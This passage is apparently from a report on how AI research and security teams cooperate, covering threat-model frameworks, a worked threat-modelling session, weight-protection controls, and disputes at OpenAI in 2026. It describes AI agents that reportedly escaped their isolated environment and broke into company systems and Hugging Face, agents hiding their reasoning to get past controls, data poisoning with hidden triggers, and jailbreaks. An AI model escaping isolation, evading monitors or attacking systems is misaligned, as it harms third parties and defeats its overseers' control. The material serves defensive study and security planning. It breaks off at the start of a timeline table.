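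Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary object" for something flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing.

A threat model can work like the museum's maps. Suppose it has an entry for the saved copies of a model's weights. The researcher uses the entry to show which copies she needs this week, and the security engineer uses it to see which accounts can read them. They may disagree about whether a foreign spy would bother to steal an unfinished model but still agree that 40 accounts are too many. But if they disagree about whether to start the run, filling in the document together won't settle it, and someone with authority has to decide.

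### What the main frameworks contain

The first widely shared framework for attacks on models was the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and the non-profit research organisation MITRE released in 2020 with help from 11 other organisations. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) named security analysts as the main audience and called securing these systems "an infosec problem". The matrix therefore copied the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking methods, which analysts already knew. Each column covered one tactic, meaning an attacker's goal, such as gaining or keeping access to a system, and listed techniques for achieving it.

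One colour marked techniques specific to machine learning and another marked those from ATT&CK. Real attacks often mixed them. In one case study, Microsoft's testers used a valid account to find a model file and its training data, developed misleading inputs on their own machines, and sent those inputs to the live service. A security analyst would recognise the misuse of an account and a researcher would recognise the misleading inputs, but each might miss the rest of the attack. The first version listed only known attacks, with no prescribed defences and no way to rank the dangers.

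The successor, MITRE ATLAS, has filled some of these gaps. It launched with 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 33 case studies and 26 mitigations in the September 2025 version, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports 84 techniques by that November. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and that much of the new material is about AI agents and large language models.

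ATLAS also grades each technique by the evidence for it, and users can now filter by grade. The lowest grade, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research setting. Filtering could help with the old argument over whether attacks on models are a present threat, because a security analyst who doubts it can hide the techniques that have worked only in research settings and see which remain.

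Google wrote its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) for a wider audience. Curry and Beanish (2025), in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, name security professionals, developers and data scientists as its readers. SAIF divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, places 15 risks on a map of these parts, and matches each risk with controls. For many controls, it also specifies whether the organisation that creates the model or the one that uses it should apply them. Version 2.0 adds guidance on agents. In September 2025 Google gave data from SAIF to an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (2025), which describes the resulting risk map as a "common language".

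The data company Databricks publishes a more detailed framework. *Agentic AI Security*, by Veuve, Khawaja and colleagues, describes version 3.0, from March 2026, which made agents the thirteenth component and added 35 risks and six controls, for totals of about 97 risks and 70 controls. The Databricks white paper (2026) separates the risks of an agent's core from those of the tools it connects to. A companion spreadsheet lets AI and security teams sort and track the risks together, which makes it the closest of these to the museum's standard form.

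| Framework | Intended readers | Contents | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial ML Threat Matrix (2020) | Security analysts | Known attacks and case studies | Planning what to monitor |
| MITRE ATLAS (monthly updates) | Mainly security staff | Attacks, graded by evidence, with mitigations and case studies | Threat modelling and red teaming |
| SAIF 2.0 | Security staff, developers and data scientists | Four components, 15 risks and matching controls | Choosing controls |
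| Databricks 3.0 | Data, AI and security teams | 13 components, about 97 risks and 70 controls | Tracking risks over time |

Government guidance has less technical detail but is more direct about cooperation. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from five countries, tells organisations to promote a collaborative culture in which data science, infrastructure and cybersecurity teams can all raise concerns. It also advises organisations to get a threat model from the AI system's developer. In *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its US counterpart expect data scientists to know about relevant threats and to help the people responsible for risk make decisions. The UK government followed in January 2025 with a voluntary code of practice that calls for security training suited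 to each person's role.

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that defines the main kinds of attack and defence. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Security teams that already use the framework would find the draft familiar, while researchers would probably find the taxonomy easier because it draws heavily on academic papers.

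### A threat-modelling session for outside data

Suppose a research group wants to fine-tune a model (train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) using 200,000 customer-service conversations from a partner company. The group has reserved a cluster for Thursday. On Monday, a researcher, a data engineer and a security engineer meet for 90 minutes with the research manager, who can accept risks on the group's behalf.

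The researcher first draws the path of the data, from the partner's server through a cleaning script to the cluster, and then from the new weights to the evaluation. At each step, the security engineer asks who can read the data and who can change it. They find that the cleaning script runs under the researcher's own account, which can also read the original model's weights. A malicious file from the partner could therefore put those weights at risk, even though the script does not need them.

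Next, they list what they want to protect, and each explains what could go wrong. The researcher says she has already verified the data, because the file matched the partner's checksum, a short number calculated from its contents. The security engineer points out that the checksum came from the same server as the file. It would reveal a damaged download, but anyone who altered the file on that server could have calculated a new checksum to match. They agree to have the partner authenticate the file with a secret key. This still wouldn't help if someone at the partner had planted false conversations in the file before the partner authenticated it.

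The data engineer offers to read some of the conversations. If an attacker planted 200 of them, or 0.1%, she would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one, and it might look normal. They turn to SAIF's controls for training data instead. Curry and Beanish suggest automated checks for unusual changes in the data's statistics, and tools that find and mask personal details. The researcher proposes another check: train one small model with the partner's data and another without it, then look for differences that the customer-service topic doesn't explain.

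By the end they have a table like this:

| Asset | Researcher's concern | Security engineer's concern | Agreed action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' private details | Deleting them could make conversations hard to follow | The model might repeat them to strangers | Replace names and account numbers with consistent fake ones | Data engineer, Tuesday |
| Accuracy of the training data | Duplicates and bad labels make the model worse | Someone may have planted examples | Authenticate the file, run statistical checks and compare two small models | Researcher, Wednesday |
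| Original model's weights | The training job needs to load them quickly | A malicious file could use the script's access to steal them | Run the cleaning script on an isolated machine under its own account | Security engineer, Tuesday |
| Fine-tuned model | It may get worse at other tasks | It may contain a hidden trigger | Test for both before anyone outside the group uses it | Researcher, with the red team, next Friday |
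| Thursday's place on the cluster | Losing it would delay the project by two weeks | A rushed exception could stay open for months | Grant temporary access that expires on Monday | Security engineer, Wednesday |

In several rows, the two people worry about the same asset for different reasons, and one action addresses both concerns. For example, comparing the two small models may reveal bad labels as well as poisoning. The manager accepts the risk that a careful attacker might still get a few examples past the checks, and writes down her name and the date when she will reconsider.

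### Safety, security, attack and vulnerability

The misunderstanding about the checksum has a close parallel in the theory. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use almost the same example to separate two words that people often confuse. If Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, she can attach a checksum:

*S* = CRC(*m*)

As with the partner's file, this guards only against accidents, because an eavesdropper who changes *m* can recalculate *S* too. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which also depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob have:

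*S* = MAC(*m*, *k*)

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. They say that a checksum deals with the first and an authentication code with the second. A self-driving car can be safe on ordinary roads but easy to hack, and a medical system can be well protected from thieves but give biased advice.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also looks at the direction of the harm. Safety usually means protecting the world from the system, and security means protecting the system from attackers. Suppose a criminal tricks a chatbot into explaining how to break into a power station. Lin and colleagues would call this a security problem because the criminal acts on purpose. Qi and colleagues would call the failure of the chatbot's safeguard a security problem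 and any damage to the power station a safety problem.

Official usage is no more consistent. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety risk. Qi and colleagues describe a US research programme on safe learning systems that excludes work on securing them against adversaries. NIST's framework for AI risk lists safety and security as separate qualities. A research group could therefore finish a "safety review" and think it had covered attackers, while the security team was still waiting for a request for a security review.

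The two fields also reason about risk differently. Safety researchers often estimate how frequently a failure occurs in normal use, while security staff consider the worst that an intelligent opponent could do. A researcher may accept a failure that happens by accident once in a million conversations. But an attacker who learns how to cause it can do so every time, so a security engineer has good reason to ignore the average. Qi and colleagues think this difference explains some arguments about jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Critics point out that jailbroken models gave bomb-making advice that was too poor to be dangerous. A security specialist can reply that the safeguard still failed, and that the same failure will matter more when models can give better advice.

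The word "attack" causes a simpler confusion. In a machine-learning paper, it usually means a method that researchers test on their own model, measuring how often it succeeds. To a security analyst, it more likely means an attempted break-in. A researcher who writes in a shared channel that she "ran 400 attacks on the new model last night" may alarm colleagues who don't know her.

Security staff and researchers can also mean different things by "vulnerability". Security staff often mean a particular flaw in a particular version of a product, which should have a CVE number and a patch. Researchers may mean a general tendency, such as the sensitivity of nearly all image classifiers to small changes. The two meanings sometimes overlap. Researchers once copied an email filter's model from the scores it attached to messages, used the copy to work out how to get malicious emails through, and received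 a CVE number for the flaw. Microsoft called this the first entry of its type for a machine-learning component in a commercial system. Ellis (2026) notes in *Dichotomies* that attackers also exploit vulnerabilities that have no CVE number, so security staff shouldn't dismiss a researcher's warning because it lacks one.

### The dispute over the agent incidents of 2026

None of these definitions fits an AI agent that breaks into a computer by itself. Lin and colleagues' list of adversaries includes hackers, criminals, states and malicious insiders, but no AI systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face suffered an attack that nobody at OpenAI had intended. AI safety specialists and cybersecurity specialists soon disagreed about what had gone wrong. By October, *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*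 (Booth, 2026) was describing a clash over how to control AI and who should judge whether it is safe.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) set out both readings in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Many safety specialists saw a failure of alignment, which means making models pursue the goals their developers intend. They expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning, and the incidents to become more common and more damaging. An interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) argued more modestly that the incidents show even frontier laboratories can't guarantee alignment in every situation. That is hard to dispute, so a laboratory can't rely on training alone.

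Kapoor and Narayanan report that most cybersecurity practitioners blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions and saw no new milestone in hacking. The practitioners' argument also has merit, because an agent without a route to the internet can't attack anyone over it, whatever its goals. Ellis similarly expects AI to make security work faster and more urgent without changing its fundamentals.

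Part of the disagreement is about who gets heard. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) complained that nobody from cybersecurity, forensics or incident response was present when AI researchers briefed US senators on extreme risks that September. The founder of an AI security company, in *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, thinks years of overhyped AI products have made security staff sceptical. The founder also argues that they focus on threats such as ransomware and privacy breaches because their employers pay them to prevent those, not because they reject worries about uncontrollable AI. The founder sells courses to them, so has a commercial reason to think training would help.

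Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position. They agree with the security side that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they don't think 30-year-old security methods are all that companies need. In their view, controlling more capable agents will also take new research, tools that make existing research usable, and organisational changes so that companies adopt them. They share the safety side's urgency, but would spend additional money on control before alignment, and would make companies liable for what their agents do. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

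A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *t* be the share of an agent's runs in which it tries to do something forbidden, and *e* the share of those attempts that get past the controls. Then

harmful runs = total runs × *t* × *e*

If agents attempt something harmful in one run out of 1,000 (*t*) and one attempt in ten succeeds (*e*), a laboratory with 10,000 runs a week should expect one harmful run a week. Halving *t* through better alignment reduces the expected harm as much as halving *e* through better isolation. The security side thinks familiar precautions could bring *e* close to zero. The safety side fears that more capable agents will raise both numbers, and if both double, the expected harm quadruples. If agents also learn to hide their attempts, the laboratory won't know *t*.

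For the agents of 2026, the security side probably has the better practical advice, because isolation is available now and works against several causes of trouble at once. The safety side has the stronger case about later models, which may get around controls that nobody has tested against them. Kapoor and Narayanan are only "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up, and their optimism depends on investment that companies haven't yet made.

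The two readings also lead people to respond differently when an agent misbehaves. A researcher may want to leave it running to learn why, while a security engineer wants to cut it off and cancel its keys. Teams can settle this in advance in a shared threat model, for instance by requiring that the agent's logs and a copy of its environment be saved automatically before staff shut it down.

### Whether frameworks change what people do

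There is plenty of evidence that security staff use and extend these frameworks. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations, including five banks, for contributing to ATLAS. In February 2026 MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped threats to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, onto ATLAS and looked for techniques that many attacks depend on, since blocking those would do the most good. But Microsoft is the only large AI developer among the 16 contributors, MITRE itself runs ATLAS, and none of this evidence shows that researchers consult it.

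There is much less evidence that shared frameworks change behaviour. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that, without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or treat them as boxes to tick. This is a consultancy's impression from its own work, and Thoughtworks placed ATLAS only in its "assess" category, for things worth exploring. Measuring teams against a framework doesn't guarantee much either, since the five teams that Gutfleisch and colleagues followed still varied widely. No published study seems to have compared research groups that use one of these frameworks with similar groups that don't.

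A framework can fail if one group writes it alone. If security staff write the threat model for the partner's data, they may forbid outside files on the cluster, which would end the project, or use terms such as "lateral movement" that a researcher has to look up. If researchers write it, they will probably cover bad labels thoroughly but miss the account that can read the model weights. Microsoft had good reasons to write the first matrix for security analysts, but calling the whole subject an information-security problem may have confirmed researchers' belief that it wasn't their problem.

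The Databricks framework is also too long to discuss risk by risk. At five minutes each, its roughly 97 risks would take more than eight hours, so a group with a cluster booked that week would skip the exercise or tick every box without thinking. The 90-minute session works better because participants draw their own system first, then use the frameworks to look for anything they missed.

Even a good threat model achieves little if nobody carries out its actions. SAIF makes "model creators" responsible for cleaning training data, which helps to divide work between a cloud provider and its customer. But inside the customer's company, that could mean the researcher, the data engineer or their manager, so the last column of the session's table needs a person's name and a date. Someone also has to be responsible for updating the table, because the researcher may add a second partner's data the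 following week without thinking to call another meeting.

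## Security controls that slow or watch researchers

Many of the actions that come out of a threat-modelling session are things researchers must do or put up with long after the meeting. An isolated machine takes longer to set up than a laptop, and a researcher whose access expires has to request it again. Security staff use the term "friction" for the time and effort that a control takes from the people who must follow it. Other controls take little time but monitor researchers, for instance by recording which files they open. Both kinds can damage relations with a security team that researchers otherwise like.

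### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the burden of following a rule against its benefits, both for themselves and for the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance falls.

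A simple version of the idea treats patience as a daily allowance. If security demands cost a researcher *c*₁, *c*₂, … *c*ₙ minutes in a day, and she is willing to spend *B* minutes on them, she will follow them all as long as

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *B*

This means that rules compete for researchers' patience. A laptop that restarts for updates at noon can leave its user less willing to follow the controls that protect model weights, so adding a trivial rule can weaken an important one. Beautement and colleagues advised organisations to use the compliance budget where compliance matters most. They also thought an organisation could change how much people are willing to put up with if it understood how they decide whether to comply.

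Seventeen interviews can't measure *B*, which presumably changes with deadlines and with what the researcher thinks of the security team. But larger studies have found similar results. *Comply or die is dead* used interviews with 126 employees and a survey of 1,256, and found that the main reason people broke security rules was conflict with productive work. These are people's own explanations, and it is more flattering to say that a rule got in the way than to admit forgetting it.

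### Shadow security

Someone who stops following a rule may still care about security. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational in the United States and Britain. They volunteered through a notice in the company newsletter and were paid the equivalent of $40 for about 50 minutes. The interviewers promised anonymity and asked about company policies without encouraging people to admit breaking them.

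All 118 knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. However, 47 described security rules that slowed their main work, and 53 said a security mechanism had blocked it. Thirteen mentioned people logging in with a colleague's account because new accounts took so long to arrive. One recalled a team member who got his own access after about four months, when he was about to leave. Another 12 kept files on their laptops because the remote connection was poor, and 37 wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used.

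Kirlappos and colleagues used the term "shadow security" for practices people adopted in place of official security rules they thought they couldn't follow. These practices were often less secure than people realised. One employee, who had no encrypted memory stick, used an ordinary one and deleted the files afterwards. He knew this wasn't perfect. Deleted files are often recoverable, and the stick could have gone missing before he deleted them.

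Managers often helped create these habits. Twenty-nine participants said their managers decided who could see which data, yet none of the three managers in the study had received security training. An AI research group could easily develop a similar habit if its leader tells newcomers to use the group's shared key until they get their own.

Eight participants said that the company seemed to ignore the security problems they reported. Kirlappos and colleagues therefore warned that a lack of complaints may not mean that a control works, because people may have given up complaining.

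The study covered volunteers from one company, who worked in fields such as customer service, finance and network maintenance. The figures count people who raised a point, not how often they broke a rule, and nobody counted the breaches that resulted. Model researchers may behave differently. They have more reason than most employees to understand computers, but they can write a script in an afternoon that gets round a control and share it with the whole group.

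### Twenty approvals a day

Suppose a laboratory requires approval for every job on its cluster, and a researcher spends three minutes per job filling in the form and checking for the answer. If she launches 20 jobs a day, she spends an hour a day on approvals, or 20 hours over a project of 20 working days.

If a researcher is willing to spend 30 minutes a day on security and other rules already take ten, the remaining 20 are enough for six approvals. She might then put her other 14 experiments into a single job and request one approval for all of them. Every job would have an approval on record, but the approver would no longer know what was running.

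The alternative is a supported default, which is a ready-made, secure way of doing a common task that is also the easiest way to do it. The security team could build a project template that creates isolated storage, issues a key that works only for that project, and blocks connections to unfamiliar addresses. The researcher spends ten minutes choosing her data and naming her colleagues, and can then launch ordinary jobs without asking anyone. If one job in 20 still needs approval because it does something unusual, she spends 60 minutes on approvals over the project and ten on the template. Her total falls by about 94%, from 20 hours to 70 minutes.

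*Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) similarly argues that people are much more likely to behave securely, even with a limited compliance budget, if the secure option is the default and the insecure one takes more effort. Nineteen of the multinational's employees said they behaved securely when a measure took little effort or came with some other business process. One mentioned a new office without assigned desks, where nobody could leave papers out overnight because someone else might sit there the next day.

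Some jobs still justify an approval. Let *p* be the chance that a job would cause a certain loss *L* if nobody checked it, and *q* the share of such cases that an approver would catch. An approval that costs *k* is worth having when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *k*

Suppose the researcher's three minutes cost the laboratory $10 and the approver's time costs another $10, so *k* is $20. If the approver catches half of the dangerous jobs, the approval pays for itself in these cases:

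| Job | Loss if it goes wrong | Approval is worthwhile if the danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experiment inside the template | $2,000 of wasted computing | 1 in 50 |
| Sending private data to a new partner | $100,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Copying a frontier model's weights to another system | $1 billion | 1 in 25 million |

The losses are invented, but any plausible figures would give a similar order. Nobody can estimate a chance as small as one in 25 million, but that isn't necessary for the weights, because the danger to them is almost certainly greater.

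The number of requests also affects *q*. Twenty researchers who each run 20 jobs a day would send 400 requests. An approver who spent three minutes on each would need 20 hours, so he would approve most of them unread. If he then caught 5% of dangerous jobs instead of half, every threshold in the table would be ten times as high. If the 380 routine jobs no longer needed approval, reviewing the rest would take him an hour a day, and he would have a reason to read each request.

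A mistake in the default template affects every project that uses it, so the security team should test the template more carefully than any single job, perhaps by asking the red team to attack it first. The team also has to keep the template convenient, because researchers will build their own environments again if they have to wait two weeks for it to support a popular new library.

### Controls on weights and research secrets

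Frontier laboratories use approvals and defaults alongside stricter controls on their most valuable assets. The 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues described 38 ways to attack model weights and five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Its recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. These limits are sensible because each additional copy or account gives a thief another chance. But a researcher who used to load a model anywhere then has to move her experiment to an approved system, and someone has to decide whether she should have access.

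Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), acting early would give the company time to learn from experience, and it expected its first attempt to be imperfect.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. A second person must authorise access to model weights, so one stolen account is not enough to reach them. Staff computers run only approved programs, which could be awkward for a researcher who, like the engineer Kyle Gallatin, wants to try five new libraries in a week.

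Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. This works because weights are large. For a file of *S* bits and a limit of *R* bits per second,

time to copy = *S* / *R*

A thief could copy one terabyte of model weights in about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. If the organisation capped outbound transfers at ten megabits per second, the copy would take more than nine days, giving security staff much longer to notice and block it. The same cap would make a researcher wait 11 hours to send 50 gigabytes of results to a partner. It would barely protect research secrets, because a one-megabyte document describing a new training method would still leave in under a second.

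Anthropic found that the limit also forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to problems. When it announced the controls, it said that its safeguards against misuse required a moderate amount of extra computing, but it did not estimate how much productivity its researchers lost to the security measures, and it may not have had an estimate. It later planned to have Security Labs engineers measure lost productivity in a mock research environment, which suggests that it wants better figures.

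Some secrets are small enough to get past a data limit, so laboratories protect them with need-to-know rules, which US weapons laboratories have long used. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had put projects, including the o1 model it developed in 2024, inside "tents". Only people admitted to a tent could see its code and data or discuss the project. OpenAI also blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval, kept some systems entirely offline and required fingerprint scans in sensitive areas.

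The changes reportedly accelerated after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Tents would do little to prevent that, because anyone with an account can collect a chatbot's answers. They are more useful against spies and careless staff. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investing heavily in security and privacy. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the company denied it was reacting to a specific breach.

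Tents reportedly slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. Over time, OpenAI began admitting people only to the parts they needed. All this comes from a few unnamed people, who may have been unusually annoyed, and nobody published figures for the delay. But OpenAI itself has acknowledged that the further restrictions it introduced after July 2026 had serious drawbacks.

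Secrecy can harm security as well as research. A researcher outside a secret project (a "tent") can't warn the people working on it that she has seen the same strange behaviour in another model. If the research team's security partner is also excluded, he can't write a useful threat model for the project, so every tent needs at least one security engineer from the start.

### The colleague as possible suspect

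Need-to-know rules imply that some colleagues might pose what security staff call insider risk, the chance that someone with legitimate access leaks, steals or damages something, on purpose or by accident. Researchers have access to the model weights and know which secrets are worth taking, and a spy or criminal may bribe or threaten one of them.

Monitoring researchers is difficult because nearly all of them are innocent. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, one of whom is planning a theft, and its monitoring system flags 90% of thieves and 1% of innocent people. The system would flag about ten innocent researchers and probably the thief, so about ten of every 11 people flagged would have done nothing wrong. Some may have been flagged for downloading large files to meet a deadline.

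How investigators treat those ten people will affect what their colleagues report later. An investigator could begin by asking the researcher for an explanation, unless that would give a real thief time to destroy evidence. The engineer embedded in the researcher's group shouldn't be the investigator, because he also has to help her with routine work such as storage. The laboratory can also tell researchers in advance what it records, who may read the records and how long it keeps them.

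Requiring two people to give authorisation each time the weights are copied can protect researchers as well as restrict them. If weights leak, a researcher can show that she couldn't have taken them alone. But two people can conspire, and a busy colleague may authorise a request without reading it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it still had to improve its protection against more sophisticated insider threats.

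Old permissions cause trouble even when nobody has bad intentions. At the multinational, 19 employees worried that the company managed access poorly, and one knew of five or six people who still had a password after leaving or changing jobs. At OpenAI, a permission that nobody had removed became part of a public dispute.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Wang was a programme manager.

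The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) says the Journal reported an allegation that the three had given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, CBS News, 2026).

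A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for it, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models open to monitoring. They wrote that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and checked with his managers throughout.

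The three also denied leaking information for a news article about new OpenAI models that might be harder to monitor, and said the article had undermined their own work. Korbak wrote on social media that talking to METR was his job. He said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing.

OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but that it hadn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox with nothing to show whom they were for. According to the three researchers, she opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

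OpenAI denied punishing the three safety researchers for their views. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company called their conduct a breach of trust and said its work required "a high degree of trust". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, including keeping outside auditors inside the company. METR declined to comment.

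The two accounts could both be partly true. Talking to METR could have been Korbak's job, and he could still have told it something he shouldn't have. The accounts differ mainly on whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the relevant policies with their dates. By 9 October it hadn't disclosed its specific reasons, though an employer may have legal or privacy grounds for saying little about individuals. The three former employees have an obvious interest in a favourable account.

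If Wang's former colleagues believe that she lost her job after promptly admitting a mistake, the next person to open the wrong email may not report it. That could happen even if OpenAI had other evidence against her, because colleagues who know only her version can't take it into account. The claim in the letter that staff are afraid to speak is plausible, but it comes from people who had just left, and no survey has tested it.

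OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had written a memo warning that the company needed to protect its weights and research secrets from spies, and had shared it with the board after a serious security incident. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on his account, Aschenbrenner says HR gave him a warning for this. The main official reason for his dismissal was another document, which he had shared with outside researchers, but he said the company told him the security memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. Mowshowitz had seen no denial. If his account is accurate, Aschenbrenner got into trouble for asking for stricter security, so researchers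 don't always want fewer controls.

Clear rules about outside contacts would have helped both sides in 2026. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external safety organisations. A written agreement for each investigation could list what the evaluator may see, who can approve further access and how quickly the approver must answer requests. Employees could then show that they had followed the rules, and the company could show which rule someone had broken.

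### Strict controls or hidden work

One argument for strict controls, even if researchers resent them, is that a laboratory can't get stolen weights back. It can cancel a leaked password, but a thief who has copied a model can keep it and make more copies. A laboratory might therefore reasonably accept a month of complaints to reduce the chance of a single theft. Those complaints also tend to make a good control look worse than it is, because researchers see the delays every day, while the thefts it prevents usually go unseen.

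Security staff can also argue that the measures people devise to replace official controls are often poor. Kirlappos and colleagues sympathised with the employees they studied, but still thought that this "shadow security" often failed to manage the company's risks. Resentment also matters less when a control works automatically, since a limit on outgoing data slows researchers down whether or not they resent it.

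The argument against strict controls is that they push researchers to work where the security team can't see them. A researcher who can't run a small test on the cluster may run it on her laptop, where the security team has no logs. Gladstone AI's second-hand stories of unsupervised experiments on laptops, if true, may be examples. Widespread rule-breaking also hides real attacks. If 13 people regularly use each other's accounts, an analyst who sees one account logged in from two cities can't easily tell whether an attacker or a colleague is using it.

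Kirlappos and colleagues warned that technical restrictions which nobody can bypass, and which the organisation refuses to change, may alienate people further and make them resist the next request. In *What Usable Security Really Means*, Kirlappos and Sasse (2014) argue that organisations neglect trusting employees to do what is right for security, which is an important part of compliance. This is good advice for most employees and most data, but it is weaker for frontier weights, where a single dishonest person could do enormous harm.

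Which argument is stronger depends on how easily people can avoid the control. Weights sit on a few large systems, and a researcher can't train a frontier model on her laptop. Strict controls on weights will annoy people but probably won't drive much work elsewhere. Code, small models and ideas are easy to move, so researchers are more likely to respond to strict rules about them by keeping copies in private folders. A laboratory would do better to use its strictest controls on weights and a short list of secrets, and supported defaults for nearly everything else. Neither the interviews nor the laboratories' own accounts test this directly, and nobody has published a comparison of thefts or hidden work under strict and relaxed controls.

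### Introducing a limit on outgoing data

A laboratory can avoid some of the resentment by consulting researchers before it introduces a control. Suppose its security team wants to limit how fast data leaves the main cluster. The team first asks each research group what data the group sends out and how it would finish its work under the limit. The team might learn that one group sends results to a partner every weekday. Kirlappos and colleagues recommended involving users in the design of controls because users know where a control will interfere with their work.

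The team then agrees with the research leaders how much delay would be acceptable and runs a two-week trial in which the system records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. During the trial, 60 transfers exceed the limit, 45 of them from groups sending results to the same few partners. The team builds a faster route that accepts only results files and delivers them only to those partners. This leaves the team 15 exceptions to consider every two weeks instead of 60.

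The security team announces the limit when it takes effect and explains that, without it, a thief could copy the weights in 13 minutes. Researchers can check the arithmetic, and some may suggest a better limit. If the reason is confidential, the team could explain it to one or two researchers their colleagues respect, who can at least confirm that it exists. The team also keeps measuring after the launch. Kirlappos and colleagues found that companies rarely did this and took silence as a sign of success. A sudden fall in transfers might mean people have become more careful, or that they have started photographing their screens instead.

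A researcher will still sometimes need to send a file larger than the limit allows on the night before a deadline. She should be able to appeal to someone who didn't write the rule and who must answer within a set time, such as an hour. The limit should stay in force while she waits, because attackers often invent emergencies to trick people into lifting controls. If her appeal is rejected, she should get a written reason. If several people win the same kind of appeal, the security team should change the rule.

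Each exception also needs an expiry date, after which the system removes it automatically. This would have ended Wang's access to the executive's email even if the IT department had lost her request. The limit itself should have a review date but no automatic expiry, because if it expired automatically, a postponed meeting could leave the weights unprotected.

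## How warnings passed between research and security at OpenAI in 2026

Security staff use "escalation" to mean taking a problem to someone with the authority to solve it, as a researcher does when she appeals against a blocked transfer. Escalation matters more when a model has started doing something dangerous, because the person who notices often can't stop it alone.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the company's research systems and of Hugging Face. Staff had seen signs of trouble since May, and OpenAI later published enough to show roughly who knew about them and when.

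### Who knew what, from May to July

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Who had the information | What they knew | What they did |
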